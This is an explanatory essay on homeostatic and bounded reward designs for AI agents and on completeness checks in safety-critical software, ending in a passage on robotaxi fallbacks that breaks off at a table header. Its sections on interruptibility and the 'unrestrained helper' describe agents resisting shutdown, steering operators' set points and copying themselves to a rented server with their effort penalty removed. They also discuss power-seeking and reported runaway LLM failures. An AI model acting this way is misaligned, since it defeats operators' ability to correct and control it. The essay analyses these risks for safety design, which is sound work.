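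The theory also explains how animals prepare for a deviation before it happens. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the animals learned to warm up at the cue, and the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response. A homeostatic agent can therefore learn to act against whatever usually precedes a deviation, but if the expected deviation doesn't come, its response will cause one.

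### Penalising too much as well as too little

The case for building AI agents on this principle appears in a blog post by Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Roland Pihlakas is an independent researcher, and Three Laws is a research collaboration. The post suggests this reward:

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,(h_i^* - h_i)^2$$

where the weight $w_i$ reflects the importance of each objective. The table compares it with two simpler scores for an agent that looks after two variables, each with a set point of 100 and a weight of 1.

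| State | Linear sum (higher is better) | Total deviation (lower is better) | Squared deviation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| (90, 90) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| (80, 100) | 180 | 20 | 400 |
| (200, 0) | 200 | 200 | 20,000 |
| (300, 0) | 300 | 300 | 50,000 |

The linear sum gives (200, 0) the same score as (100, 100), and gives (300, 0) a higher score than either. If the variables are food and water, the highest-scoring agent has three times the food it needs and no water. Scoring by total deviation from the set points already corrects this, so most of the improvement comes from having set points. Squaring the deviations adds a preference for two small shortfalls over one large one of the same total.

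Squared penalties still permit bad trades. Suppose a factory agent has a production target with a weight of 1 and a target of zero injuries with a weight of 1,000. A production shortfall of 100 units carries a penalty of 10,000, while three injuries carry a penalty of 9,000, so the agent lowers its total penalty if it closes the shortfall by injuring three people. Pihlakas lists this kind of problem among the open challenges. Giving some objectives absolute priority would rule out the trade, but the agent could then accept extreme losses in lower-ranked objectives to serve a top-priority one.

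A similar difficulty affects designs that combine set points with an ordinary task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews agents that monitor internal variables such as energy, temperature and mechanical strain. It proposes a reward equal to the task reward minus a penalty for leaving the preferred ranges, and suggests that this may stop task success from compensating for an internal breakdown. But task success can still compensate unless the task reward has a ceiling. If the penalty is 20,000, any plan that earns more than 20,000 extra task points still increases the total reward.

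The choice of variables also affects safety. Set points for a robot's own energy and temperature keep it working, but they also give it an incentive to stay in operation. Set points for the state of a patient or a building create that incentive only indirectly.

Another design choice is whether to combine the objectives into one number. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built two agents that moved around a grid collecting four resources as their reserves of each slowly ran down. One agent had a single neural network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four networks, together about the same size as the single one, and each learned from the drive for one reserve. This agent chose its moves by adding up the four networks' ratings.

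The agent with four networks reached stable reserves sooner than the single-network agent and needed almost no random exploration, because pursuing one resource took it to places where its other networks also learned. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one reserve at 20, far above its set point of 5. The single-network agent lost control of the other three reserves and didn't clearly recover, while the four-network agent kept them steady.

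One reason may be the formula. Dulberg and colleagues used exponents of 4 and 2, so the stuck reserve alone contributes a drive of 225. If another reserve then improves from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0, the combined drive falls by about 0.002, compared with 1 before the fault. A variable that nobody can correct therefore greatly reduces the reward for correcting the others. A plain sum of squares, as in Pihlakas's formula, avoids this because closing that gap always gains 1 point.

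### Does the agent come to rest?

Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to stop working once its variables are near their set points. Such an agent, asked for 100 paperclips, would make about 100 and then stop, whereas a maximiser would keep making more.

An agent that is unsure whether it has hit its target may keep checking. Suppose its target is 100 paperclips and it has counted 100, with a 1% chance that the true number is off by one. Its expected squared-error penalty is 0.01. A second, independent count reduces that to about 0.0001, and a third to about 0.000001. If counting carries no penalty, the agent always gains a little by counting again or installing a better camera, so the target alone doesn't make it stop. With a penalty of 0.001 per count, it makes the second count and skips the third.

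Pihlakas partly anticipates this, warning that an agent with an excessive safety constraint might use up the universe's resources verifying its own safety, and calling for diminishing returns on safety checks as well. Competing objectives also help, because counting takes time away from them. A tolerance band helps further. If any number from 95 to 105 carries no penalty, an error of one paperclip no longer matters, and the agent gains only by guarding against larger errors.

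Language models have shown related behaviour in *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which they choose the settings for physics simulations. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, although it had been told that every attempt added to the computation used. They also found the opposite error, in which a model stopped as soon as a simulation converged and missed a solution that needed less computation. An instruction to stop at a "good enough" result relies on the model to judge which results qualify.

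### Are the stakes smaller?

Set points make some gambles less attractive. A paperclip maximiser offered either 100 paperclips for certain or a 1% chance of a million will take the gamble, because it is worth 10,000 paperclips on average. For an agent with a set point of 100 paperclips, winning that gamble would be a very bad outcome, because it would overshoot the target by 999,900.

However, while the squared penalty cannot fall below zero, it has no upper limit. A 1% chance of a deviation of 1,000 carries an expected penalty of 10,000, the same as a certain deviation of 100. The agent may therefore have good reason to take drastic measures against unlikely events. A designer can cap the penalty, but once the penalty reaches the cap, the agent gains nothing by preventing further deviation.

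### Is the agent easier to interrupt?

A maximiser has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can produce nothing while it is off. Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent has much less reason to resist. Its designers build it to assume that its set points may change, so it gains little from long-term plans. Once it reaches equilibrium, it has no strong incentive to prevent new tasks. Its objectives can also include remaining agreeable to its operators.

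How well this works depends on how the agent scores a future with a different set point. Suppose an operator wants to lower a set point from 100 to 50. If the agent judges the future by the old value, it loses 2,500 points for every step spent at 50, so it gains by preventing the change. If it judges each step by the set point in force at the time, it has no reason to resist, but it gains by steering the operator towards set points that are easy to meet. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes nor to steer the operator, and acknowledges that the details still need working out and testing.

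An agent with targets can also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because its variables may drift while it is off. Suppose a variable starts at its target and drifts by one unit a step when nobody controls it. Over 20 steps, the squared deviations add up to 2,870, so an agent that plans 20 steps ahead has a clear reason to stay on. For an agent that plans only two steps ahead, the total is 5. Most of the reduction in the incentive to resist shutdown therefore comes from the short planning horizon, which a designer could also give a maximiser. Learning could also make the agent work against its operator. If deviations regularly follow the operator's arrival, the agent may learn to counteract them as soon as the operator arrives, as the animals did in response to the cue for ethanol.

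### The unrestrained helper

A commenter under Pihlakas's post raised a more general problem with mild agents. In the commenter's example, an AI's only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and every thought and action carries a small penalty. The AI won't build a fortress around the bin for a minute gain in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part of the copy that penalises effort. That takes little effort, and the copy would then keep working to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Adding more objectives doesn't obviously help, since the original can attend to those while its copy builds the fortress.

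Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is one of several necessary properties and was never meant to be sufficient. Pihlakas disputed that the helper would have no downside for the main agent. The main agent would be responsible for whatever its helper did, and a properly built helper would consider the main agent's other set points, so it would stop work on the walls when they began to harm something else. Pihlakas also called the order unrealistic, because someone who asks for 100 paperclips normally intends to take them away, and then nobody needs the bin to stay full.

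The last point is good advice on how to write a goal. The others depend on which set points the agent has. A set point for electricity use gives the agent a reason to avoid a helper whose fortress uses electricity, but if the fortress blocks a road and no set point concerns roads, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking it. The reply also assumes a properly built helper, whereas the objection is that the agent gains by building a different kind.

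Another commenter thought the design suited agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that could not create large numbers of copies. Designers can enforce part of that condition from outside, for instance by denying the agent any way to rent a server. This would make the agent a bounded controller, and the same restriction would limit a maximiser in the same way.

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 paperclips accepts any plan that yields at least 100, including one that yields a billion. Homeostatic scoring rejects the billion-paperclip plan. Without further objectives, neither rule distinguishes making 100 paperclips quietly from making 100 by taking over a factory.

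Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficers can share maximisers' troubling tendency to seek power, which means moving to positions from which many outcomes remain possible. This usually includes staying alive. In their main example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the character if it goes left, but if it goes right it can reach either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six goals. A maximiser chooses death under the two goals that value death most, and survival under the other four.

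A satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes at or above its threshold gives these counts:

| Threshold | Goals that make death more likely | Goals with equal chances | Goals that make survival more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At every threshold, at least as many goals favour survival as death. The general theorem depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Suppose that for every goal that leads the agent to a small set of outcomes, one can swap the values it assigns to outcomes and get several distinct goals that lead the agent to a larger set. Then most variants of any goal lead to the larger set. The theorem does not require the agent to be good at maximising.

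However, the theorem counts possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. Its condition is also so broad that it is met even by an agent that ignores its goal and picks outcomes at random, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. Nobody would expect such an agent to try to gain control of anything. The theorem therefore doesn't measure how hard a satisficer would work to keep its options open.

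The same counting argument applies to set points. An agent can hold a room at 18 °C, 20 °C or 24 °C only while it is running, so it has a reason to stay on for almost any temperature a designer might choose.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the optimisation and leaves the goal as it is. Jessica Taylor proposed it in the mid-2010s as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It starts from a base distribution $B$, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a competent human worker, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks from that part at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it behaves as the worker would on a day in their best tenth, as measured by the score.

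This gives a guarantee about harms that the score leaves out. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the probability means that the quantilizer has to scale up what remains by $1/q$. It therefore chooses any action $a$ with a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $B(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the hidden cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{B(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_B[c]$$

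The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the trusted source chose the action. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is.

Suppose a human worker would choose a plan that does £1 million of damage one time in a thousand, and that the other plans do none. The worker's expected damage is £1,000 per decision. Suppose the score ignores the damage and ranks that plan first. A maximiser always chooses it and does £1 million of damage each time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it one time in a hundred, so its expected damage is £10,000 per decision, which equals the bound.

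This partly addresses the problem of the unrestrained helper. If the worker would launch such a program once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in ten thousand, however useful the helper would be. The guarantee depends on the worker's behaviour, so a base distribution copied from software engineers who launch AI agents every day would give little protection.

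The risk also accumulates over many decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the worker in the damage example has a 9.5% chance of causing the disaster at least once, and the quantilizer a 63% chance. Lowering $q$ improves the score of the chosen actions but loosens the bound, so a designer has to decide how much extra risk a better result is worth.

Language models make one version of this easy to build. If a program draws ten plans from a model and uses the one that scores best, no plan is more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single draw. This bound holds for any score, so a designer could also rank the plans by their distance from a list of set points.

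### Language models with targets to hold

These arguments concern agents that really do optimise the score they are given. A language model that reads about a set point in its instructions may behave differently. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Their four tasks were text-only versions of themes that Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, had built into small grid worlds:

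- harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left
- hold one variable at a set point despite random changes
- hold two independent variables at set points of 100
- divide up to 10 units a step between two totals, where each extra unit earns less than the one before

Each model played every task in ten runs of 100 steps. At every step it received the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

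Both models largely succeeded with one variable, but with two, both sometimes drove one far above its set point. In one run, GPT-4o mini had both variables within 5 units of their set points at step 7, but then began adding too much to the second, which was 309 units too high by step 31. From there, the amount it added rose by 5 units a step, with a few breaks, from 15 to 325. The second variable ended 10,978 units above its set point of 100. By then the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points a step, against a reward of 325 for the units consumed. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this run, the first variable never strayed more than 10 units from its set point, so the model was still doing part of the task.

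In the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with balanced choices such as 4 and 6. From step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first total, which reached 1,076 by the end while the second stayed at 154. By then, another unit for the second total would have earned about seven times as much as one for the first. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in a companion post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that an explicit hint about balancing helped considerably but did not prevent every failure, and that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong.

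The harvesting task produced milder errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then, in one run, harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It could have harvested 5 units at every step, and under the task's formula the stock would still have returned to 20.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these patterns as resembling a runaway optimiser. They suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximising, or have learned from training rewards that add objectives together. The run with the rising numbers fits copying better than maximising. The task set no upper limit on consumption, so a model maximising it could have entered a million straight away. Adding five each time looks more like continuing a number sequence. The abstract of a newer version of *BioBlue* also hypothesises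 pattern copying, and leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with more than one objective.

The reward may also have contributed. The models earned a point for every unit they consumed, although the penalties soon outweighed these points many times over.

The experiment shows that a language model with clear rules and complete feedback can hold its set points for a while and then abandon one. A short test would have missed this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print selected runs and give no failure rates, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. They reason that averages would hide failures that start at different steps and affect different objectives. That is true of an average curve, but a count of failed runs would avoid this problem.

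The results do not carry over directly to the much stronger models of late 2026 either. The two models also had to answer with numbers alone, so they could not work out a decision in writing or write a program to make it for them. The program would be very short, since it would only have to add whatever is missing and otherwise add nothing.

### A controller placed around the model

A designer can have ordinary code hold a set point and use the language model only for language. Sharma (2026) does this in *Gubernaut*, which is meant to return a chatbot to a calm state when insults or flattery make it heated, defensive or too eager to agree.

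A small model first rates each message from the user for intensity $I$, from 0 to 1, and for friendliness $v$, from −1 to +1. A fixed program then updates a number called arousal:

$$\text{arousal} \leftarrow \text{arousal} + g \cdot I \cdot \max(0, -v) - d$$

where $g$ and $d$ are constants and the program keeps the result within fixed limits. When arousal is high, the program instructs the main model to answer the evidence and ignore the hostility, and makes its choice of words less random. After such an episode, if the user is no longer hostile, it tells the model that the tension is over. A separate count of repetition detects when the conversation is stuck.

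Sharma keeps the constants secret, so the values in this example are invented. With $g = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, a message with an intensity of 0.8 and a friendliness of −0.9 raises arousal by 0.26. Three such messages raise it from 0 to 0.78, and eight friendly ones bring it back to 0. A friendly message doesn't raise arousal, even if it is excited.

Sharma tested the system with scripted provocations on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and had each model judge the replies of all four. In 15 of the 16 pairings the judge rated the replies as calmer with the controller, and in 13 the difference was statistically significant. The exception was a difference of −0.04 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm and had little room to improve.

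Sharma compared the model with the controller to the same model under a plain assistant prompt. Sharma had planned but not yet run a comparison with a fixed instruction to stay calm, so the improvement may come from the instructions rather than from the regulation. Sharma's main evidence for regulation is that arousal rises under attack and falls after an apology, with all four models. But arousal is a number the controller computes from the user's messages, which followed the same script each time, so arousal would rise and fall in much the same way whatever the main model replied.

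Gubernaut is a feedforward controller because it measures the disturbance rather than the variable it is supposed to regulate, like a system that cools a battery according to the motor current. If the main model doesn't follow an instruction and answers an insult with an insult, the controller detects the failure only if the user's next message is angrier. The system logs every instruction and reply, so a person could find the failure afterwards. To close the loop, the small model would also have to rate the replies.

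## How do designers make sure every situation has a response?

The controller around Sharma's chatbot computes arousal from two numbers that a small language model supplies. It also needs a rule for when the model returns a word instead of a number, or returns nothing. Designers of aircraft, reactors and computer networks have the same problem with far more inputs, and they have developed several ways to check that a set of rules covers every situation.

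### Two tests for a set of rules

Suppose a controller has $n$ rules, and rule $i$ applies to an input $x$ when the condition $C_i(x)$ is true. The rules are complete if at least one condition holds for every possible input:

$$\forall x:\; C_1(x) \lor C_2(x) \lor \dots \lor C_n(x)$$

They are consistent if no two rules with conflicting responses ever apply to the same input:

$$\forall x:\; \lnot\,\big(C_i(x) \land C_j(x)\big) \quad \text{for every conflicting pair } i, j$$

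A set of conditions is complete if joining them all with "or" gives a tautology, a formula that is always true. The set is consistent if joining any two conflicting conditions with "and" gives a contradiction, a formula that is never true.

Here is a first draft of rules for the heater and cooler of the electric car's battery pack, with the temperature $T$ in °C.

| Rule | Condition | Heater | Cooler |
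|---|---|---|---|
| A | $T < 15$ | on | off |
| B | $15 < T < 30$ | off | off |
| C | $T > 28$ | off | on |

At exactly 15 °C no rule applies, and this will happen often with a sensor that reports whole degrees. At 29 °C rules B and C both apply and give conflicting instructions for the cooler. No rule applies either if the reading is missing or the sensor sends the text "ERR". To repair the table, the designer first defines a valid reading, such as a number from −40 to 85 that arrived within the last two seconds.

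| Rule | Condition | Heater | Cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no valid reading | off | on, with a warning to the driver |
| B | valid, and $T < 15$ | on | off |
| C | valid, and $15 \le T \le 30$ | off | off |
| D | valid, and $T > 30$ | off | on |

A reading is either valid or not, and a valid one is below 15, from 15 to 30, or above 30. Every input therefore matches exactly one rule, so the table passes both tests.

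It would also pass them if rule A switched everything off, or left the heater on. The designer has to use knowledge of batteries to choose rule A's response. Hard driving with the cooler off overheats the pack within about 17 minutes, while the cooler at full power takes 25 minutes to bring the pack from 25 down to 15 °C, where it only begins to deliver less power. Cooling is therefore the better guess in a moving car, but in a car parked on a winter night it would chill a cold battery for no benefit.

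### Values, silence, start-up and overload

The completeness test is easy to pass. The rule "If the temperature is above 30 °C, run the cooler; otherwise, do nothing" passes it, even though a broken sensor falls under "otherwise" and the system does nothing. In *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, Jaffe and Leveson (1989) point out that a specification with only two requirements can be logically complete. They argue that the test becomes useful when designers write their assumptions about the world into the conditions, because each assumption then needs a rule for when it fails. Much of their paper lists assumptions that the specification of any safety-critical control program should state.

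The specification should give a range of legal values for every input whose value affects an output, and a response to any value outside that range. It should also require the program to log each violation, since an unexpected value is a sign that the world differs from what the designer assumed. A response that suppresses such values can hide evidence that the range is wrong. According to Jaffe and Leveson, the hole in the ozone layer over the South Pole went undetected for six years because a program treated such extreme readings as errors and suppressed them.

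A rule for missing input, such as "If no reading arrives for 10 seconds, sound the alarm," needs to specify when the waiting period begins. Designers should start the clock at an event the program can observe, such as the previous reading, and allow for a new reading that arrives just too late to stop the alarm.

A program also needs a rule for a command that appears to have no effect. In one steel plant, a digital thermometer's power supply burned out as a furnace restarted after repairs, and the thermometer kept reading zero. The controller ordered full power, as it should from a cold start. The furnace should have reached its operating temperature within an hour, but the program did not detect that the reading had stayed at zero, and after four hours the furnace had burned itself out. A range check would probably have missed the fault, because zero is a believable reading for a cold furnace.

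Information needs an expiry time so that a system doesn't act on it when it is out of date. During a test of a B-1A bomber, someone in the cockpit pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door while a mechanical lock was holding it open. When the maintenance crew removed the lock several hours later, the door closed unexpectedly. The engineers responded by putting a time limit on all commands.

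Start-up needs separate rules because the world changes while the computer is off. In a chemical plant, a computer was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed a reactor when the operators took it off-line to modify the software. When it restarted, it continued from the old count, and the reactor received too much feed. The battery's cooler has a similar weakness if it uses hysteresis, because the controller's action between the two limits depends on whether the cooler is already on, and a restart may lose that information. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) requires an "unknown" value for every variable that describes the controlled process. The variable takes that value at start-up and after any interruption, so the designer has to write a rule for it.

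Finally, every computer has a limit to how fast it can handle input, so the specification should state a maximum rate and a response to anything above it. Jaffe and Leveson mention an Australian bank whose central computer could not cope with the load, so its cash machines paid out whether or not the customer had the money. They say the program's main options in such a case are to warn an operator, tell the senders to slow down, ignore some channels, give slower or less accurate answers, or drop some functions. The program should also wait before returning to normal, or the same load may immediately overwhelm it again.

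These criteria can also reveal a missing function. If a program must warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, the specification probably also needs a message that the aircraft is back at a safe altitude.

Two more researchers joined Jaffe and Leveson for a journal version, *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (1991). Engineers turned the criteria into checklists, and *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, credited to Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, rephrases them as 16 questions in plain English. One is whether the software has a specified response to an input that arrives when it shouldn't. By 2000 the original 26 criteria had grown to nearly 60. Leveson reports that engineers found them very useful but hard to apply as a checklist, so she built most of them into a specification language with a field for each item. Designers must fill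 in each field or state that it does not apply. Leveson tried the language on a simple altitude switch, and the criteria exposed a flaw in her first draft, which had merged two sets of operating modes that can occur together.

Similar demands now appear in official rules. NASA's *SWE-134* requires safety-critical software to start in a known safe state, check its inputs and outputs, and reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. It also requires the software to respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent the hazard.

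### Checking the TCAS II rules

Twenty conditions that can each be true or false have over a million combinations, so nobody can check a large specification by hand. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw describe a technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory that automatically finds missing cases and conflicting rules in specifications written as tables.

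TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, was a harder test. It tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions for evasive action to the pilots if a collision is imminent. Its specification is a little over 400 pages long. In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Leveson, who had helped write that specification, defined completeness and consistency tests for such documents and tried out their tools on this one. Czerny and Heimdahl later focused on some of its most complex rules in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*.

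These rules sort other aircraft into four classes: other traffic, proximate traffic, potential threat and threat. Czerny and Heimdahl asked whether an aircraft could meet the conditions for being downgraded from proximate to other traffic and those for being upgraded to a threat at the same time. If so, the specification would require evasive action against an aircraft that it also classed as no longer close. Their first tool reported over four million combinations in which both sets of conditions seemed to hold.

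All of these reports were false. The tool was fast because it treated each condition as either true or false and ignored what the condition meant. Given the battery rules, a tool like this would treat "$T < 15$" and "$T > 30$" as independent, and report that both can be true at once, with the heater and the cooler running together. Czerny and Heimdahl also used a theorem prover, PVS, which is slower but can do enough arithmetic to rule out such combinations.

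No tool can supply a fact that is missing from its model. The TCAS II specification had a true-or-false variable for whether the other aircraft was reporting its altitude, and a separate state that tracked altitude reporting as "yes", "lost" or "no". The state had to be "yes" whenever the variable was true, but the model treated the two as unrelated. Once Czerny and Heimdahl added this fact and switched on some simple arithmetic reasoning, the first tool found no conflict. PVS, which they had stopped after more than a day on the original rules, confirmed the result in 45 seconds with the extra fact.

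An added fact can also hide a real conflict. If the variable and the tracked state could briefly differ in flight, for example because one is updated before the other, the tool would exclude the combinations in which the conflict could occur. The designer has to justify the fact as carefully as the rules.

Czerny and Heimdahl analysed 14 more pairs of rules. Five proved consistent at once, but the tools still reported up to 46 conflicts in each of the other nine, and these seemed genuine on inspection. The specification's maintainers then explained that when two such rules compete, the one for the higher-level state takes precedence, so none of the pairs conflicted. The analysis confirmed no errors in these parts of TCAS II, but it showed that reading the rules correctly depended on a convention that the analysts had not applied and that a programmer could also have missed.

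### Compilers and catch-all responses

A compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can run, can apply the completeness test every time a programmer changes the code. In languages such as Rust and Swift, a programmer can define a data type with a fixed list of variants. A temperature reading, for instance, could be a number, missing or invalid. When the code branches on the variant, the compiler in effect adds a last case for "anything else" and checks whether any value could reach it. If the programmer forgot to handle a missing reading, that value would reach the added case, so the compiler rejects the program and reports the omitted variant.

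Comparisons between numbers are harder to check. Rust's compiler doesn't try to prove that "$T < 15$", "$15 \le T \le 30$" and "$T > 30$" cover everything, so it requires a further case. The three conditions cover every real number, but they are all false for NaN ("not a number"), a special value that the variable can also hold in standard computer arithmetic. NaN results from operations such as dividing zero by zero.

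Compilers resolve most overlaps by choosing the first matching case. The program then always has a single response, but it may be the wrong one. With the draft battery rules in their original order, a temperature of 29 °C leaves the cooler off, even if the designer wanted it on.

A programmer can also pass the compiler's check with a catch-all response, which covers every case that no other rule does. Suppose the battery's catch-all is "for anything other than a number, repeat the last command". That is reasonable when one reading goes missing. Then the manufacturer fits a new sensor, and the engineers add a variant for "too hot to measure". The catch-all covers the new variant too, so the compiler doesn't flag the places where the program would otherwise have no case for it. If the last command was to leave the cooler off, the cooler stays off while the pack overheats.

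Some catch-alls are unavoidable, because nobody can list every message that may arrive over a network or every object that may lie in a road. A robotaxi that stops for anything it cannot classify is using one. Catch-alls are less dangerous if programmers use them only for inputs from outside the system and list every variant they defined themselves. It also helps if the catch-all raises an alert whenever it runs. Where an input needs no action, Jaffe and Leveson recommend an explicit "do nothing" rule, which records that someone considered the case.

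### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that computes the scores needs a file listing the features it uses, which Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to all its machines. In November 2025 the file listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for up to 200.

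Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file selected columns by table name without specifying the database. Before the change it returned one set of columns, but afterward it also returned those of the underlying tables, and the file grew to more than 200 entries, many of them duplicates. When the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software loaded the file, it detected that the file exceeded the limit and produced an error. The code handled this error with `unwrap`, a Rust instruction that returns the value if there is one and otherwise crashes. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

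The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

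The code already had a response to every case, so exhaustiveness checks would not have prevented the outage. Other checks would have.

| Check | Effect on this failure |
|---|---|
| Compiler's exhaustiveness check | None, because `unwrap` covers both the value and the error |
| Completeness test on the rules | None, because "at most 200" and "more than 200" cover every file |
| Ban on `unwrap` in live code | Rejects the code before release, but does not supply a better response |
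| Check of the file's size and duplicates before sending | Stops the bad file at its source |
| Return to the last valid file | Keeps the service running with slightly old data |
| Gradual release of new files | Confines the crash to a small share of traffic |

Jaffe and Leveson's criterion for out-of-range values falls somewhere in between. It requires designers to write down how the system will respond to an oversized file, and a reviewer would probably have objected if the response were "crash, and stop serving customers".

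In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, started releasing configuration files gradually, and configured its services to keep the last valid configuration where possible. If no valid configuration exists, a service either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, whichever is less harmful. Letting some bots through for an hour is usually better than taking a website offline, but a login service should block traffic it can't check.

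The older version of the traffic software kept running when it received the oversized file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore also blocked large numbers of real visitors. The software had a defined response for this case too, but it was the wrong one. A separate value for "no score", like Leveson's "unknown", would have required each blocking rule to include an action for requests without a score.

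Less than three weeks later, the older version was the one that failed. According to a second report by Cloudflare (2025), engineers used a kill switch on 5 December to turn off an internal testing tool. They had often used the switch before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The older software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it looked for results that the rule had never produced. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries. The newer software, written in Rust, did not have this error, which Cloudflare says languages with strong type systems prevent. This time the code had no case for missing results, and a compiler can detect that kind of omission.

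### Inputs that nobody modelled

A proof of completeness covers only the inputs in the model. Leveson notes that the tests ensure that some rule always applies, but not that the designers have specified every assumption about the environment or a response to every condition it can produce. Jaffe and Leveson call completeness internal if one can check it from the document alone. External completeness includes questions such as whether an autopilot should also control the throttle, which its designers can answer only by studying the aircraft and its purpose.

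One aircraft's weapons system kept the load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks from alternate sides. An early version did this even when the plane was upside down, and the released object dented the wing and rolled off. Rules based only on weight can cover every possible weight and still ignore the plane's orientation. In another case, a test pilot commanded the landing gear to rise while the aircraft was standing on the runway. The computer had a defined response to that command, which was to raise the gear, and this damaged the aircraft.

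Wrong inputs can also look valid. NASA's list of lessons includes the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when a program supplied data in pound-force seconds to navigators who expected newton-seconds, making each figure too small by a factor of about 4.4. A rule for missing data would not catch such an error, and a range check would catch it only if the range were narrow.

A table that looks complete may make omissions harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments in which people with an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people with no description. In one, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants diagrams of the ways a system can fail, with some causes left out. Both novices and experts failed to consider the missing causes, although the experts could have been expected to know them. Reviewers may therefore find more gaps if they write down what could go wrong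 before they read the rules.

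## Why can a system with a response for every case still do the wrong thing?

A complete set of rules can still lead to the wrong action, because the system must also recognise which case it is in and be able to carry out the response. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misjudged a collision and dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis had a rule for dark lights, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. There were so many requests at once that some cars stood waiting in the road.

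### The minimal risk condition

An automated car that cannot or should not continue its trip seeks a "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, the engineering society SAE's document defining the levels of driving automation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the name is too strong. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he notes that J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk is not the lowest available. A car stopped on the hard shoulder meets that definition, and a car stopped in the middle of a junction arguably does too.

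Cruise's cars stopped in different ways depending on how much of the car still worked. After a malfunction that might affect its driving, a car pulled over, parked and switched on its hazard lights. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Pulling over clears the road, but the car has to drive a little further, so it needs information about what is around and underneath it. Stopping in the lane requires much less information but leaves an obstacle for everyone else.

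### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) released an investigation of a San Francisco crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green at about 9:29 pm. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

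| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
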